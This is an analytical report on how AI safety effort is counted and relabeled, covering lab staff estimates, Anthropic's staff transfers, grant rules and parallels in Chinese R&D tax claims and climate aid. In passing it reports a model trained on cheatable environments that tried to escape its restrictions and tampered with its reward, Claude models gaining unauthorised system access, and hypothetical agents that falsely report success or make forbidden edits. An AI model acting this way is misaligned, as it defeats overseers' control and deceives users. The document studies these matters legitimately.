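In March 2026 a Bloomberg Opinion columnist tried to find out how many people work on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. According to the column in Mint, the companies declined to provide staff figures, so the columnist asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to estimate them. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources, and found 373 people working on safety out of more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4%.

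Glass.ai used a wide definition that included people who make AI follow human values, keep systems secure, or try to stop chatbots from worsening users' mental health. It also considered people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", temporary safety fellows, and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. The column describes all 373 as working full time on safety, which is hard to reconcile with including bug bounty participants. Some of them may not be employees, in which case they should not be counted in either the 373 or the 11,000.

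But counts based on public profiles will also miss people. An engineer who studies deceptive models may have no LinkedIn page, or one that gives only a job title. The columnist acknowledged that the search probably missed relevant staff.

To see how much these errors matter, suppose a share *a* of the 373 people Glass.ai counted work mainly on safety, and these people make up a share *b* of everyone who does. The true number is then 373 × *a* ÷ *b*.

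| Counted correctly (*a*) | Safety staff found (*b*) | True number | Share of 11,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 373 | 3.4% |
| 60% | 90% | 249 | 2.3% |
| 60% | 40% | 560 | 5.1% |
| 90% | 40% | 839 | 7.6% |

Nobody has measured *a* or *b*, so the lower rows are only illustrations. Glass.ai would have to have missed about two-thirds of the safety staff for the true share to reach 10%, even if it counted nobody wrongly. It is therefore fairly certain that safety staff are a small minority under Glass.ai's definition, though the exact percentage is uncertain.

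The safety share also depends on the denominator, and the 11,000 presumably includes salespeople, lawyers and recruiters. If half of the employees were technical, and all 373 safety staff were among them, safety staff would make up 6.8% of technical staff.

Glass.ai attributed 119 of the 373 to Anthropic. Dividing that March count by the roughly 5,300 employees that The Week reported in November 2026 gives 2.2%, but any hiring between the two dates would make the share look too low.

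### "Not siloed into one function"

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic told the columnist that the estimates were too low but declined to give better ones. xAI did not reply. OpenAI said it had large and growing safety teams, and Google DeepMind said an extensive team contributed across the company. Anthropic said safety was part of all its key teams, "not siloed into one function", and that the figure of 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI.

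There is good evidence that some safety work happens outside safety teams. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes problems with the company's environments, the practice tasks it uses in reinforcement learning. Some environments let a model earn a high score by cheating, and by spring 2026 staff were building new ones faster than the company could check them. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its production environments for about a month and asked the people responsible to test and fix them. It flagged more than 10% of these environments for problems.

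To test what such flaws can do, Anthropic then deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the resulting model tried to break out of its restricted environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several of the company's public models misbehaved to that degree. Fixing the environments therefore probably made Anthropic's models safer, but a search of job titles would miss many of the people who fixed them.

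But the flagged problems also included broken tasks and misconfigurations, and fixing those improves training. Because the work is dual-purpose, a company could defend counting everyone responsible for an environment as safety staff, or counting none of them.

Counting people by safety title can also overstate how much safety work a company does. Anthropic says its alignment researchers develop ways to train Claude to be helpful as well as harmless and honest, and work on the ideal "assistant" persona. Counting the whole team as safety staff would treat some work that mainly improves the product as safety work.

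Anthropic's reply is a fair objection to the count, but it doesn't provide a replacement. Suppose 1,000 engineers each spend 5% of their time on safety. Together they do as much safety work as 50 full-time staff, but a company that calls safety part of everyone's job could describe all 1,000 as contributing to it. Converting part-time work into full-time equivalents would remove most of that ambiguity. Anthropic could also publish the number of people whose day job is reducing risks, since its reply implies that this number exists.

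The chief executive's description is no more exact. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI risks, and to informing the public about them. Readers could disagree about whether six percent is substantial.

The columnist thought the companies' silence suggested that safety might not be the priority they claim. The silence may suggest this, but the column also notes that these companies are secretive about most of their work. Small staff numbers are also weak evidence of low importance, because a few people can achieve a lot. One person was the main author of the constitution that sets out Claude's values, and a core team of roughly a dozen did much of the protein-folding work that won DeepMind's chief executive a Nobel Prize, though the columnist presented both as signs of how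 little companies invest in such projects.

### The 150 product engineers

Announced transfers look easier to interpret because the company says how many people moved and where they went. On August 31, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to "security, reliability, and privacy". Some researchers had also left pretraining (the first and largest stage of building a model) or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security.

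The transfer effort began in early April. Anthropic set conditions that each team had to meet before returning to its previous work, and most teams had met them by early summer, so many of the engineers had probably gone back by the time readers learned about the transfers. The post followed incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, which made it easy to misread the transfers as a response. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* used the present tense, reporting that the company "is seconding" the engineers.

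The company said staff working on the effort had reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to model weights or customer data, blocked outgoing traffic from computing clusters by default, and made internal services verify each other's identity. These are sensible security measures, but none is safety research. Reliability is a product-quality goal, and privacy protects customers whether or not AI is dangerous.

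Anthropic described the transfers in a section on security, named the work plainly, and didn't call any of it safety research. Relabeling would occur only if somebody later added the 150 people to a count of safety researchers. That would raise Glass.ai's figure for Anthropic from 119 to 269, although the transfers lasted only a few months. If each person stayed for three months, together they contributed about 38 years of work, less than a third of what 119 people do in a year.

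### The November transfers

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented the company's recent actions as first steps towards voluntarily following the AI legislation he was proposing. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models), and was now moving more than 100 others, about 2% of its workforce, including some senior technical leaders.

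The full headline of Mathur's article says that 100 staff moved "to safety work", while the article specifies alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* likewise mentions safety, security and alignment. The measures Anthropic announced at the same time give some idea of what those projects involve.

| Announced work | Closest kind of work |
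|---|---|
| Fixing more than 18,000 internal security issues | Security engineering |
| Building restricted computing clusters for the most sensitive models | Security engineering, which also protects trade secrets |
| Replacing outside software with the company's own | Security engineering |
| Improving reinforcement learning environments and pretraining data | Dual-purpose work |
| Checking whether new algorithms are safe and easy to monitor before adopting them | Safety research |

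Only the last is clearly safety research, though alignment projects presumably include more of it. Mathur gives only a total for the transferred staff, so the number working on alignment could be ten or ninety.

These transfers are still stronger evidence of a change in priorities than a new label would be. They took people away from building the next model, and the company accepted a six-week delay in an industry where, as Amodei noted, leading American developers are often only a few months apart. A transfer would be suspect if people kept their old tasks under a new heading. If an engineer repaired reinforcement learning environments in October and still repairs them in January as part of an "alignment" project, the company is doing no more safety work than before. It is doing more if someone who used to make training faster now looks for ways to monitor it.

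### Who decides what to publish

Amodei conceded the main weakness of documents like these when he wrote of Anthropic's long model cards and risk reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", as *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) pointed out. A company that wanted to look safer could leave a bad result out of a system card without relabeling anything, and readers would have no way to notice.

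Companies do publish some results that make them look worse. OpenAI put Astra's harder-to-monitor reasoning among its seven main safety points. Anthropic disclosed that some training runs had accidentally used a model's private reasoning, which might teach models to hide their thinking. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (December 2026), thezvi praised such reports for revealing embarrassing or alarming things. He also doubted that anyone could write a reporting requirement that a determined company couldn't game, and cited the separate framework Anthropic had written to comply with California's AI safety law, SB 53. He thought this showed that the company would give the law one document and keep another "for real". That seems a little harsh, because Anthropic openly describes one framework as its legal compliance document and the other as a voluntary policy that can go further.

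The weakness of Glass.ai's staff estimate is that it depended on how employees describe themselves online, though not on what the companies chose to disclose about their staffing. If the firm repeated its search the same way every year, readers could learn more from a rise or fall than from the original estimate of 373. But if regulators or investors began to rely on such counts, the easiest way for a company to double its reported safety staff would be to change the job titles of existing employees.

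## Grant proposals and funding calls

A researcher applying for a grant can easily reword a project's description to present it as AI safety research, and the grantmaker reads that description before anyone has done the work. Projects on robustness, interpretability, evaluation or reliability need the least rewording because they can reduce harm but also appeal to companies that only want a better product.

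### One project, two proposals

Suppose a university team wants to make a coding agent more reliable. It might describe the project to a software company like this:

> The agent fails on 20% of long tasks. We will collect 10,000 failed runs, train the agent to check its work against the user's instructions, and halve the failure rate. Users will spend less time correcting its code.

The same team could write to a safety funder:

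> Coding agents sometimes exceed their instructions or report success when they have failed. As people give them more work, these failures will become harder to catch. We will collect 10,000 failed runs, train the agent to check its work against the user's instructions, and halve the failure rate.

Both descriptions are true, and they propose the same data, training and target. The second gives a different reason for caring about the result.

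The target doesn't show which failures the team would remove. Two possible outcomes of the project can be compared with waiting for the next model.

| Failures per 1,000 tasks | Now | Next model alone | Next model, outcome A | Next model, outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistakes in the code | 150 | 90 | 60 | 90 |
| False reports of success | 30 | 22 | 21 | 6 |
| Edits the user had forbidden | 20 | 20 | 19 | 4 |
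| Total | 200 | 132 | 100 | 100 |

Both outcomes halve the failure rate, and both prevent 32 failures that the next model would still have made. In outcome A, 30 of those 32 are ordinary mistakes. In outcome B, all 32 are false reports or forbidden edits, which make an agent harder to supervise. The safety proposal would fit either outcome, so a grantmaker who wanted B would need to ask more questions:

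- Will the team report forbidden actions separately from ordinary mistakes?
- How many of these failures would the next model avoid anyway, and what comparison will show it?
- Would the team keep a method that prevented forbidden edits but made the agent finish fewer tasks?
- Who will use the trained model and the 10,000 runs afterwards?
- What would the team do without the grant?
- What result would convince the team that its method doesn't improve safety?

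When asked what the team would do without the grant, an applicant can say whatever sounds best. The first two questions are harder to evade because the answers commit the team to measurements that the funder can check later.

### What five funders required

The US government's National Science Foundation ran the *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* programme (2023) in partnership with two philanthropic organisations, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, issued *A Call for AI Safety Research* in 2025. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets out the rules for a fund that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched in July 2025.

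The two most recent calls are from 2026. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* is the research agenda for a philanthropic programme. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* is a joint call with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, Google.org and ARIA, a British research agency. The joint call covers risks that arise when AI agents belonging to different people or companies interact.

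| Funder | Deadline | Money | Rule on capability or product work |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | May 26, 2023 and January 16, 2024 | $20 million in total, up to $1.5 million per project | Excludes safety gains that come mainly from better standard performance |
| Open Philanthropy | April 15, 2025 | About $40 million in total, typically $50,000 to $5 million per grant | Varies by research area |
| UK AISI | September 10, 2025 | £15 million at launch, typically £50,000 to £1 million per project | No exclusion in the application guidance |
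| Schmidt Sciences | May 17, 2026 | Up to $1 million, or $1 million to $5 million and above, per project | Excludes near-term product engineering and generic capability tests |
| Cooperative AI Foundation and partners | August 8, 2026 | Up to $1 million per project | Asks whether commercial interests would solve the problem anyway |

NSF came closest to banning relabeling. It excluded projects whose safety benefit would be mainly "a downstream effect" of better scores on performance measures unrelated to safety, such as accuracy on standard tasks. That describes outcome A well. But NSF's list of safety properties included robustness and "reliability amid uncertainty", so the coding team could argue that its failure rate was already a safety metric. The exclusion therefore depended on what reviewers counted as a safety metric.

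NSF also asked for the most proof. Applicants had to define safety precisely, list the conditions under which it would hold, provide a way to check it that was at least partly automated, and plan rigorous tests. For grants above $800,000, the tests had to include experiments on an actual system. NSF returned proposals without review if they left out any required section.

A precise definition makes relabeling much harder. Suppose the coding team promised that its agent would edit a forbidden file in fewer than one in 10,000 tasks. To show this with 95% confidence, the team would need about 30,000 representative test tasks with no violations. A team that only wanted to fix ordinary mistakes would be unlikely to volunteer for that much testing.

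In *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide to the 21 research areas in its funding call, Open Philanthropy wanted research on jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment to study "competent violations", in which a model effectively pursues a goal it shouldn't. It did not want cases where the model merely hallucinates, misunderstands or makes a mistake, because it expected developers to eliminate those failures as they made models more capable. Funding for this research therefore depended on whether ordinary progress was expected to fix the failures being studied.

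The condition would rule out outcome A and perhaps part of B. An agent that deletes a failing test and then reports success looks much more like it is pursuing a goal than one that mistakenly reports success because it misread the result. Open Philanthropy conceded that there is "no bright line" between mistakes and goal pursuit, and preferred studies of agents acting over several steps, where a consistent aim is easier to see. It set different conditions for other research areas, so this one applied to only part of the call.

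Open Philanthropy also asked for only a 300-word expression of interest at first, and aimed to reply within two weeks. Strong applicants then sent more detail about their plans and budget. Open Philanthropy thought that these details and a short video call would probably be enough to decide on a small grant, while larger grants would need further discussion. It warned that it might ask applicants to connect their proposals to its worries about misaligned AI, but a good writer can make that connection for almost any project.

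Schmidt Sciences asked applicants for a plausible argument that their project, if successful, would meaningfully reduce risks from advanced AI. It also published a list of common weaknesses in proposals, including vague methods, no explanation of what researchers would learn from a negative result, and benchmarks offered without evidence that they measure the right thing and predict how models behave in use. A coding team that reported only a failure rate would struggle to provide that evidence.

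In its research agenda, Schmidt Sciences also asks researchers what evidence would show that a method had changed the goals a model learns, rather than improved its performance in familiar conditions. This question bears directly on the two coding outcomes. If it is still open, reviewers can hardly settle it by reading a proposal.

The Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners asked about "philanthropic fit", meaning whether a failure of markets, coordination or incentives makes companies unlikely to solve the problem. Customers already pay for agents that make fewer mistakes, so outcome A would do badly on this test. Outcome B might do badly too, since customers also dislike agents that edit forbidden files. It is a sensible way to decide where charitable money is needed, but it can exclude real safety research that a company would pay for.

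UK AISI judged applications on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use, and whether the team could deliver. Its guidance has no rule against capability work and leaves the full scope to a separate set of research priorities. The overview page, *Our priority research areas*, gives two aims: preventing AI systems from carrying out actions that threaten collective security, even if they try to, and designing systems that don't attempt such actions. A narrow aim can screen out unrelated work without a formal exclusion, though here too the applicant makes the case that the project serves the aim.

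UK AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after the team reports on its milestones, and checks a final report against the agreed outcomes. These checks protect UK AISI from a team that takes the money and does something else. They don't protect it if the team promised a lower failure rate, UK AISI accepted that as alignment research, and the team delivered it.

### Eligible doesn't always mean safety

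Funders also exclude work for reasons unrelated to capability. NSF would not fund research on securing AI systems against adversaries, while Open Philanthropy listed jailbreaks among its favourite topics. Schmidt Sciences excluded misuse filters and any jailbreak hunting that had no link to the basic science of robustness, and it sent projects solely about interpretability to a separate programme. A researcher might therefore disguise one kind of safety research as another to fit a funder's scope, which could mislead the funder but isn't relabeling capability work as safety.

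A call for proposals can also fund capability measurement openly. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* on improving capability evaluations required new benchmarks to be relevant to global catastrophic risk and to have evidence that they measure what they are supposed to. Someone classifying grants by title could easily mistake such a project for ordinary capability work.

Other calls deliberately leave their scope open. On August 24, 2026, Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* offered up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's model-training service. The company said its list of topics was "non-exhaustive on purpose" and invited anyone whose safety project could use more credits to apply. One suggested topic was training models to get much better at defending computer systems while getting only slightly better at attacking them. This work is meant to improve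 safety but also adds capability, so whether it is worth funding depends on how much more the models improve at defense than at attack.

Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, with a deadline of October 31, 2026, offers money, computing and office space in San Francisco and Berlin for both AI-driven science and AI safety. A project that uses AI to speed up scientific discovery can honestly apply under the first heading, but it would be an error to count the programme's whole budget as AI safety funding.

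### An early disclosure form

Researchers could describe a project's effects on capability themselves, so that reviewers don't have to guess. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, 2022) proposes a sheet of questions for this, which researchers answer about their own work and can attach to a paper. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster.)

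In the first part of the sheet, which covers safety, researchers explain how the work might reduce existential risk and which hazards it addresses. They also assess whether the results rest on strong assumptions and whether the method would make AI systems less capable or less useful, in which case competitive pressure might stop companies from adopting it.

In the second part, researchers explain why their work improves safety more than general capabilities, and name a way it could speed up capabilities. They also state whether it advances tasks that capability researchers already work on, or general goals such as efficiency, reasoning and following clear instructions, and whether its safety benefit accompanies or results from better capabilities. The following year, NSF made a similar concern grounds for exclusion.

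The coding team would have to admit that its project improves instruction-following whatever the outcome. The project could still be good safety research, since dual-purpose work can be worth doing. But a team expecting outcome A would also have to admit that the safety benefit would come from better capability, or write something it knew to be misleading.

Researchers assess their own work, which is an obvious weakness. The questions are also poorly suited to research on problems such as a chatbot's medical errors, because they concern existential risk. Hendrycks and Mazeika later contributed to the 2024 benchmark study by Ren and colleagues, which replaced some of this judgment with measurement.

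Even unverified answers can be useful if the funder keeps them. Suppose an applicant writes that a project won't make training more efficient, then publishes a paper advertising 30% faster training. The applicant may not have expected that result, but the funder can ask about the discrepancy. If the proposal had never mentioned efficiency, the funder would have no earlier statement to compare with the paper.

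### Evidence from funded projects

The evidence that applicants relabel work to win grants is mostly testimony, such as the claim in the 2024 benchmark study, which the study did not measure. Grantmakers who read hundreds of proposals may well know of cases, but those cases are weak evidence of how often relabeling happens. The rules and award announcements of these programmes show what funders wanted and whom they chose, but not what applicants would have proposed without the call.

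UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* gives the most detailed account of screening. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, fewer than one in 13 of those received, and new partners raised the total funding available to £27 million. UK AISI gave no breakdown of why it rejected the rest. They could have been infeasible, unoriginal or too expensive, so the rejection rate is not an estimate of relabeling.

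UK AISI also helped shortlisted applicants sharpen their "theory of change", the argument for how their research would lead to safer AI. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals. A team's final application would probably contain more safety language than its first, partly because the funder had asked for it. This change would be suspicious only if the planned experiments stayed the same and had little to do with the new argument.

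One of the three projects UK AISI chose to describe is clearly dual-purpose. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. It is hard to predict which of many possible solutions an ordinary optimiser will reach. Their method should reach different solutions with known probabilities, which might let developers steer training away from misaligned models.

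The project will also test whether a change to the model's attention blocks, the parts that relate words to one another, can speed up training and improve performance. Dean and Larsen's strict rule would count that as capability work. If the researchers get faster training but no useful control, the grant will have paid mainly for capability research. That would be disappointing, but it wouldn't prove relabeling, because UK AISI publicly announced both aims and the researchers will test whether predictability gives practical control.

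The American awards are harder to assess. NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects in the first year of its programme. According to ExecutiveGov, one project was on distributional reinforcement learning and another was on a reinforcement-learning system guided by a formal specification. A sceptic might see these as ordinary machine-learning topics with "safe" added to the title.

Distributional reinforcement learning can be used for safety or to improve performance, and a project's title won't show which is intended. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent estimates the average reward from each action, while a distributional one estimates the whole range of possible rewards. Suppose one action always earns 10 points, and another earns 12 points 99% of the time and loses 188 points the other 1%. Both average 10 points, so the ordinary agent has no reason to prefer either. The distributional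 agent can take the rare large loss into account and avoid it. Researchers also use the technique just to get higher scores.

Some winners may not have needed to change their research much to fit the call. The GRASP Laboratory, a robotics group at the University of Pennsylvania, reported that its affiliated faculty had won one award in each of NSF's two size categories. One project, by Nikolai Matni and George Pappas, links a system's design before use with its adaptation during use to keep the whole system safe. Control engineers worked on safety guarantees for aircraft and robots long before this call, so a proposal that closely resembles a team's earlier work may still be sincere safety research.

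Outsiders can't easily check how reviewers handled the doubtful cases. NSF treats reviews as confidential, although applicants receive them and the philanthropic partners could see them without the reviewers' names. Each lead researcher must write a public summary of the project's outcomes, which NSF posts as submitted. The researcher also certifies that the reports are accurate and complete. This certification discourages false accounts of what the team did but leaves the researcher free to choose how to describe the benefits.

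A better study would start with the proposals. Reviewers who didn't know which projects had won funding could compare the promised experiments with the resulting papers, and classify each paper by its main contribution. They could also classify the papers the teams wrote before applying. The Alignment Project's 41 unsuccessful shortlisted proposals would make a useful comparison group, because UK AISI thought them good enough for a full application.

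Suppose safety papers rose from 30% to 50% of grant winners' output, and from 30% to 45% of output among the runners-up. The grants would then account for perhaps five points of the winners' 20-point rise, and wider interest in safety for the rest. If the winners' share stayed at 30% even though they had promised safety research, relabeling would be more plausible but not certain, since experiments fail and some safety results are hard to publish.

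### Recruiting researchers from other fields

The main reply to the charge of relabeling is that funding calls are partly meant to get researchers to describe their work differently. Open Philanthropy encouraged people to apply even if they had "barely thought about" its topics, and to have a low bar for sending an expression of interest. It wrote that many researchers had switched to safety over the previous few years and done useful work, but gave no figures. UK AISI invited proposals from anyone who saw connections between their own research and its two aims.

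A funder that wants newcomers has to expect proposals that resemble the applicants' earlier work. An expert in software testing knows more than most safety researchers about finding rare failures, and her easiest first project will probably use methods she already knows. Rejecting her because she changed the label from "reliability" to "safety" since last year would defeat the purpose of the call.

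The value of a funding call depends mainly on whether it changes the research as well as the description. If the coding team starts recording forbidden edits, compares its method with the next model and accepts some loss of speed, the call has changed the team's research. If the team rewrites only the introduction, the funder has paid for product research. The grant could still do some good, because the team may meet safety researchers and choose a better project next time. If ten such grants cost $200,000 each and two of the recipients go on to do safety research they would not otherwise have done, the funder has paid $1 million per recruit, which may be more than it would cost to train graduate students.

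Funders can make it more likely that their grants support safety research by helping applicants refine their proposals before awarding the money. The Alignment Project gave shortlisted teams about four weeks with an assigned researcher, which was enough time to turn, for example, a general promise about reliability into an experiment on forbidden actions. A panel independent of those researchers made the final assessment. UK AISI had expected to open another round in summer 2026, but its *The Alignment Project* page now says that a similar programme is unlikely this year. The institute does plan other academic grants.

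## Relabeling measured in research tax breaks and climate aid

Nobody has measured how often AI companies or grant applicants relabel their work, but researchers have measured relabeling in two older fields. In China, companies reported ordinary expenses as research to get a tax cut. In foreign aid, donor governments marked projects as climate-related whose descriptions had little to do with climate.

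### China's tax cut for research

China's InnoCom programme taxed companies' profits at 15% instead of the standard 25% if they spent a large enough share of their revenue on research and development. From 2008, the minimum was 6% for firms with sales below 50 million yuan (about $8 million), 4% for medium-sized firms and 3% for firms with sales above 200 million yuan. A firm that fell just short lost the whole tax cut, much as a developer could under the proposed minimum safety shares.

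In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) used tax records for about 300,000 manufacturing firms a year from 2008 to 2011. They first counted how many firms reported each level of R&D relative to sales. Small firms bunched at 6%, medium firms at 4% and large firms at 3%, which were the thresholds for a tax cut at each size. Firms did not bunch at the thresholds for other sizes. Without a tax cut, the count should change smoothly from one level to the next.

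Before 2008, large foreign-owned firms paid low taxes anyway, and their research spending showed no clear bunching at 3% of sales. They began to bunch there after the 2008 reform ended their special rates. The tax cut explains this change much better than a natural tendency to spend 3% on research does.

To estimate how much the programme raised reported R&D, the economists fitted a smooth curve to the firms well away from each threshold. They extended it to the firms near the threshold to approximate what those firms would have reported without the programme. In 2011, average reported R&D among the firms near the threshold was about 10% above this estimate for small firms, 17% for medium firms and 25% for large ones.

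### How the accounts revealed relabeling

Bunching can't show whether a firm hired more researchers or relabeled its expenses. Chen and colleagues could investigate this because Chinese accounting rules put R&D under "administrative expenses", along with office salaries, business travel and equipment. Officials and executives told them that moving costs within this heading was the most likely kind of manipulation.

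Take an invented firm with sales of 1,000 million yuan, which needs to report 30 million yuan of R&D.

| Millions of yuan | At first | If it does more research | If it relabels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported R&D | 22 | 30 | 30 |
| Other administrative expenses | 60 | 60 | 52 |
| Total | 82 | 90 | 82 |

If the firm relabels, its other administrative expenses fall from 6% of sales to 5.2%. Chen and colleagues found a drop of the same size among real large firms at the 3% threshold, equal to about a quarter of the R&D they needed to report. The drops were 1.3% of sales for medium firms and 1.4% for small ones. The economists found no drop when they tested each group at another group's threshold. Sales didn't jump at the thresholds, so there was no sign that firms were understating revenue to make their R&D look larger.

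The drop alone doesn't give the share of R&D that firms relabeled, because firms that aim for the threshold differ from those that don't. Chen and colleagues therefore built a model in which each firm weighs the tax cut against the cost of real research and the risk of a penalty for relabeling. They adjusted the model until 30,000 simulated firms closely matched the real ones on measures including the bunching, the drop in other expenses and the higher productivity of firms above the threshold. They used large firms, which do more than 80% of the R&D.

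In the fitted model, relabeling accounted for an average of 24.2% of reported R&D. The share was 4.3% for a firm at the tenth percentile and 42.3% at the ninetieth. These figures appear to cover only the firms that responded to the tax cut, not all Chinese firms. The same firms also increased their real research, by a median of 16.4%.

Some of the drop may have come from firms that had undercounted their R&D for years and corrected their accounts once the tax cut made that worthwhile. When Chen and colleagues assumed that real changes like this caused a quarter of the drop, their other estimates barely moved. But they couldn't see what any particular expense was for, and if innocent corrections caused most of the drop, 24.2% would be too high.

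In the model, larger rewards also encourage more relabeling. With a 6% threshold, cutting the special tax rate from 21% to 10% raised the relabeled share by almost ten percentage points. Even so, a threshold can work better than a tax credit open to every firm, because auditors can concentrate on the few firms that claim to have reached it. A regulator enforcing a minimum safety share would have very few companies to audit.

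### Aid projects marked as climate-related

Aid donors use a labeling system run by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. For each project, an official records whether climate is a "principal" objective, a "significant" one or neither. In theory, a donor would not have funded a "principal" project without its climate aim. A "significant" project has another main purpose, but the donor has designed or adjusted it to help with climate too.

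The first climate label, introduced in 1998, covered only mitigation (work that limits greenhouse gases). Michaelowa and Michaelowa (2010) checked how donors had used the label. Their paper, *Coding Error or Statistical Embellishment?*, appeared in *World Development* in 2011. It covered 636,962 aid projects by 21 donors from 1995 to 2008. Donors had marked 10,414 of these as climate-related. Michaelowa and Michaelowa searched the project descriptions for keywords, read the matches to remove irrelevant ones, and then checked the marked projects that the search had missed. The marked projects included tobacco control, a "love movie festival" and work on the "monetary climate" in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

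Their data give very different shares of mislabeled projects, depending on the rule.

| What counts as mislabeled | Projects | Share of marked projects |
|---|---|---|
| The description shows no link to climate | 3,226 | 31% |
| The same, plus descriptions too vague to judge | 6,093 | 59% |
| No identifiable mitigation, as the official definition required | 7,616 | 73% |

The 73% figure follows the official definition most closely, but it includes projects that help countries adapt to climate change, such as flood defences. The OECD's guidance mentioned adaptation in one place, so a donor could break the rule by mistake. The 31% figure is therefore better evidence of plainly wrong labels.

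Even so, a fairly low error rate could produce most of these mistakes. Donors had assessed about 130,000 of the projects. They marked only about 6% of the assessed projects that had no identifiable mitigation, but these made up nearly three-quarters of all the assessed projects they marked. Honest errors can inflate the reported share of safety research in the same way when the true share is small. Donors also left 3,254 mitigation projects unmarked, more than the 2,798 they marked correctly, though they had never assessed some of the unmarked ones. A government that only wanted a higher total would have marked these mitigation projects first.

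Michaelowa and Michaelowa tested for political motives by comparing the labels with conditions in each donor country. For each extra percentage point of parliamentary seats held by green parties, donors labeled about 0.1 percentage points more of their projects as climate aid, regardless of what the projects contained. Left-wing governments mislabeled slightly less, perhaps because they cared more about doing real climate work. Politics seems to have influenced the labels, but the effects were small, and the models explained at most about 15% of the variation. More effective bureaucracies also mislabeled less, which suggests that carelessness was part of the problem.

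*Assessing the credibility of how climate adaptation aid projects are categorised* examined the separate label for adaptation, which donors began using for aid given in 2010. Weikmans, Roberts and colleagues (2017) read the titles and descriptions of all 5,200 projects that donors had given this label for 2012. They accepted a project if its title or description contained a clear adaptation aim, including building resilience.

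They rejected 3,444 projects, or 66%, and could not judge another 439. Donors had claimed $10.1 billion of adaptation aid, but the accepted projects were worth only $2.35 billion. Eight of the ten most expensive projects had a stronger label than their descriptions justified. One rejected project was the redevelopment of a resort on the Pacific island of Niue.

A second round of sorting by subject pointed to confusion as well as exaggeration. The researchers classed 56% of projects as environmental work with no adaptation component, 14% as mitigation and 28% as unrelated to either climate or the environment, and they couldn't categorise the other 2%. (These shares leave no room for genuine adaptation projects, so they presumably describe only the projects that failed.)

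### How donors replied

The OECD secretariat, which compiles donors' figures, answered Michaelowa and Michaelowa in 2010. According to Weikmans and colleagues, it objected that keywords miss many kinds of climate work and that donors may know far more about a project than its public description shows. It also objected to counting a project worth a few thousand dollars the same as one worth $100 million, and to using data from years when labeling was voluntary.

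The 2017 study dealt with most of this by reading every description, adding up the money and using a year when labeling was standard. The descriptions still lacked detail, so a two-line summary might leave out a real adaptation component. The study also had only one round of coding, so nobody independently repeated the judgments.

Under the OECD's rules, a project can be labeled as adaptation only if its documents explicitly state that aim. When the OECD secretariat reviewed the labels in 2013, it found that the descriptions of projects labeled "significant" rarely did so. A Swedish review of Sweden's own aid found that only half of its adaptation labels were correct, and Finland and Switzerland reached similar conclusions about theirs. These reviews are the best evidence that the labels were often wrong, because the donors had little reason to exaggerate their own mistakes.

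### Later audits

Reading thousands of descriptions is slow, so later researchers trained language models to do it. In *Consistent and Replicable Estimation of Bilateral Climate Finance*, Toetzke, Stünzi and Egli (2022) classified 2.7 million aid projects from 2000 to 2019. Their estimates of climate finance for 2016 to 2019 were about 64% lower than the official ones, according to Climate Change AI's *Using Machine Learning to Track International Climate Finance* (2022). The model applies the same rule to every donor but, like the earlier readers, depends on short project descriptions.

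Such a model also needs reliable examples to learn from. *Using Text Classification with a Bayesian Correction for Estimating Overreporting* (2022), which looked for exaggerated adaptation aid, names the quality and quantity of labeled examples as its main challenge. Researchers need similar examples to measure the model's errors. If a classifier accepts a share *s* of genuine projects and a share *f* of the others, and it accepts a share *q* overall, then

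true share = (*q* − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*).

In the earlier example of honest mistakes, reviewers reported a safety share of 9.5% because they misclassified 5% of safety projects and 5% of other projects. The formula gives (9.5 − 5) ÷ (95 − 5), which recovers the true share of 5%. But this works only if somebody has measured the reviewers' error rates.

The latest official review, *Restoring trust in the climate finance regime* (2026) by the UN trade and development agency (UNCTAD), found that accounting changes appeared to explain much of the recent growth in climate finance, and reported "widespread mislabeling" in case studies. Development Initiatives' *Climate finance* found that most of the growth had come from projects with the looser "significant" label. Devex reported, based on the group's calculations, that almost 40% of climate finance for lower-income countries in 2021 went to projects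 that "would have happened anyway", up from under 26% in 2016.

Many of those projects may be correctly labeled, since the "significant" category allows them. But their growth shows how a total can rise without much new work when it counts projects with another main purpose. A safety total that counted all dual-purpose work could grow the same way.

### Using these methods on AI

| What the methods need | AI companies | AI safety grants |
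|---|---|---|
| A threshold with a large reward | Only proposed minimum shares | No minimum safety share |
| Many organisations reporting | A few large developers | Hundreds of applicants to some calls |
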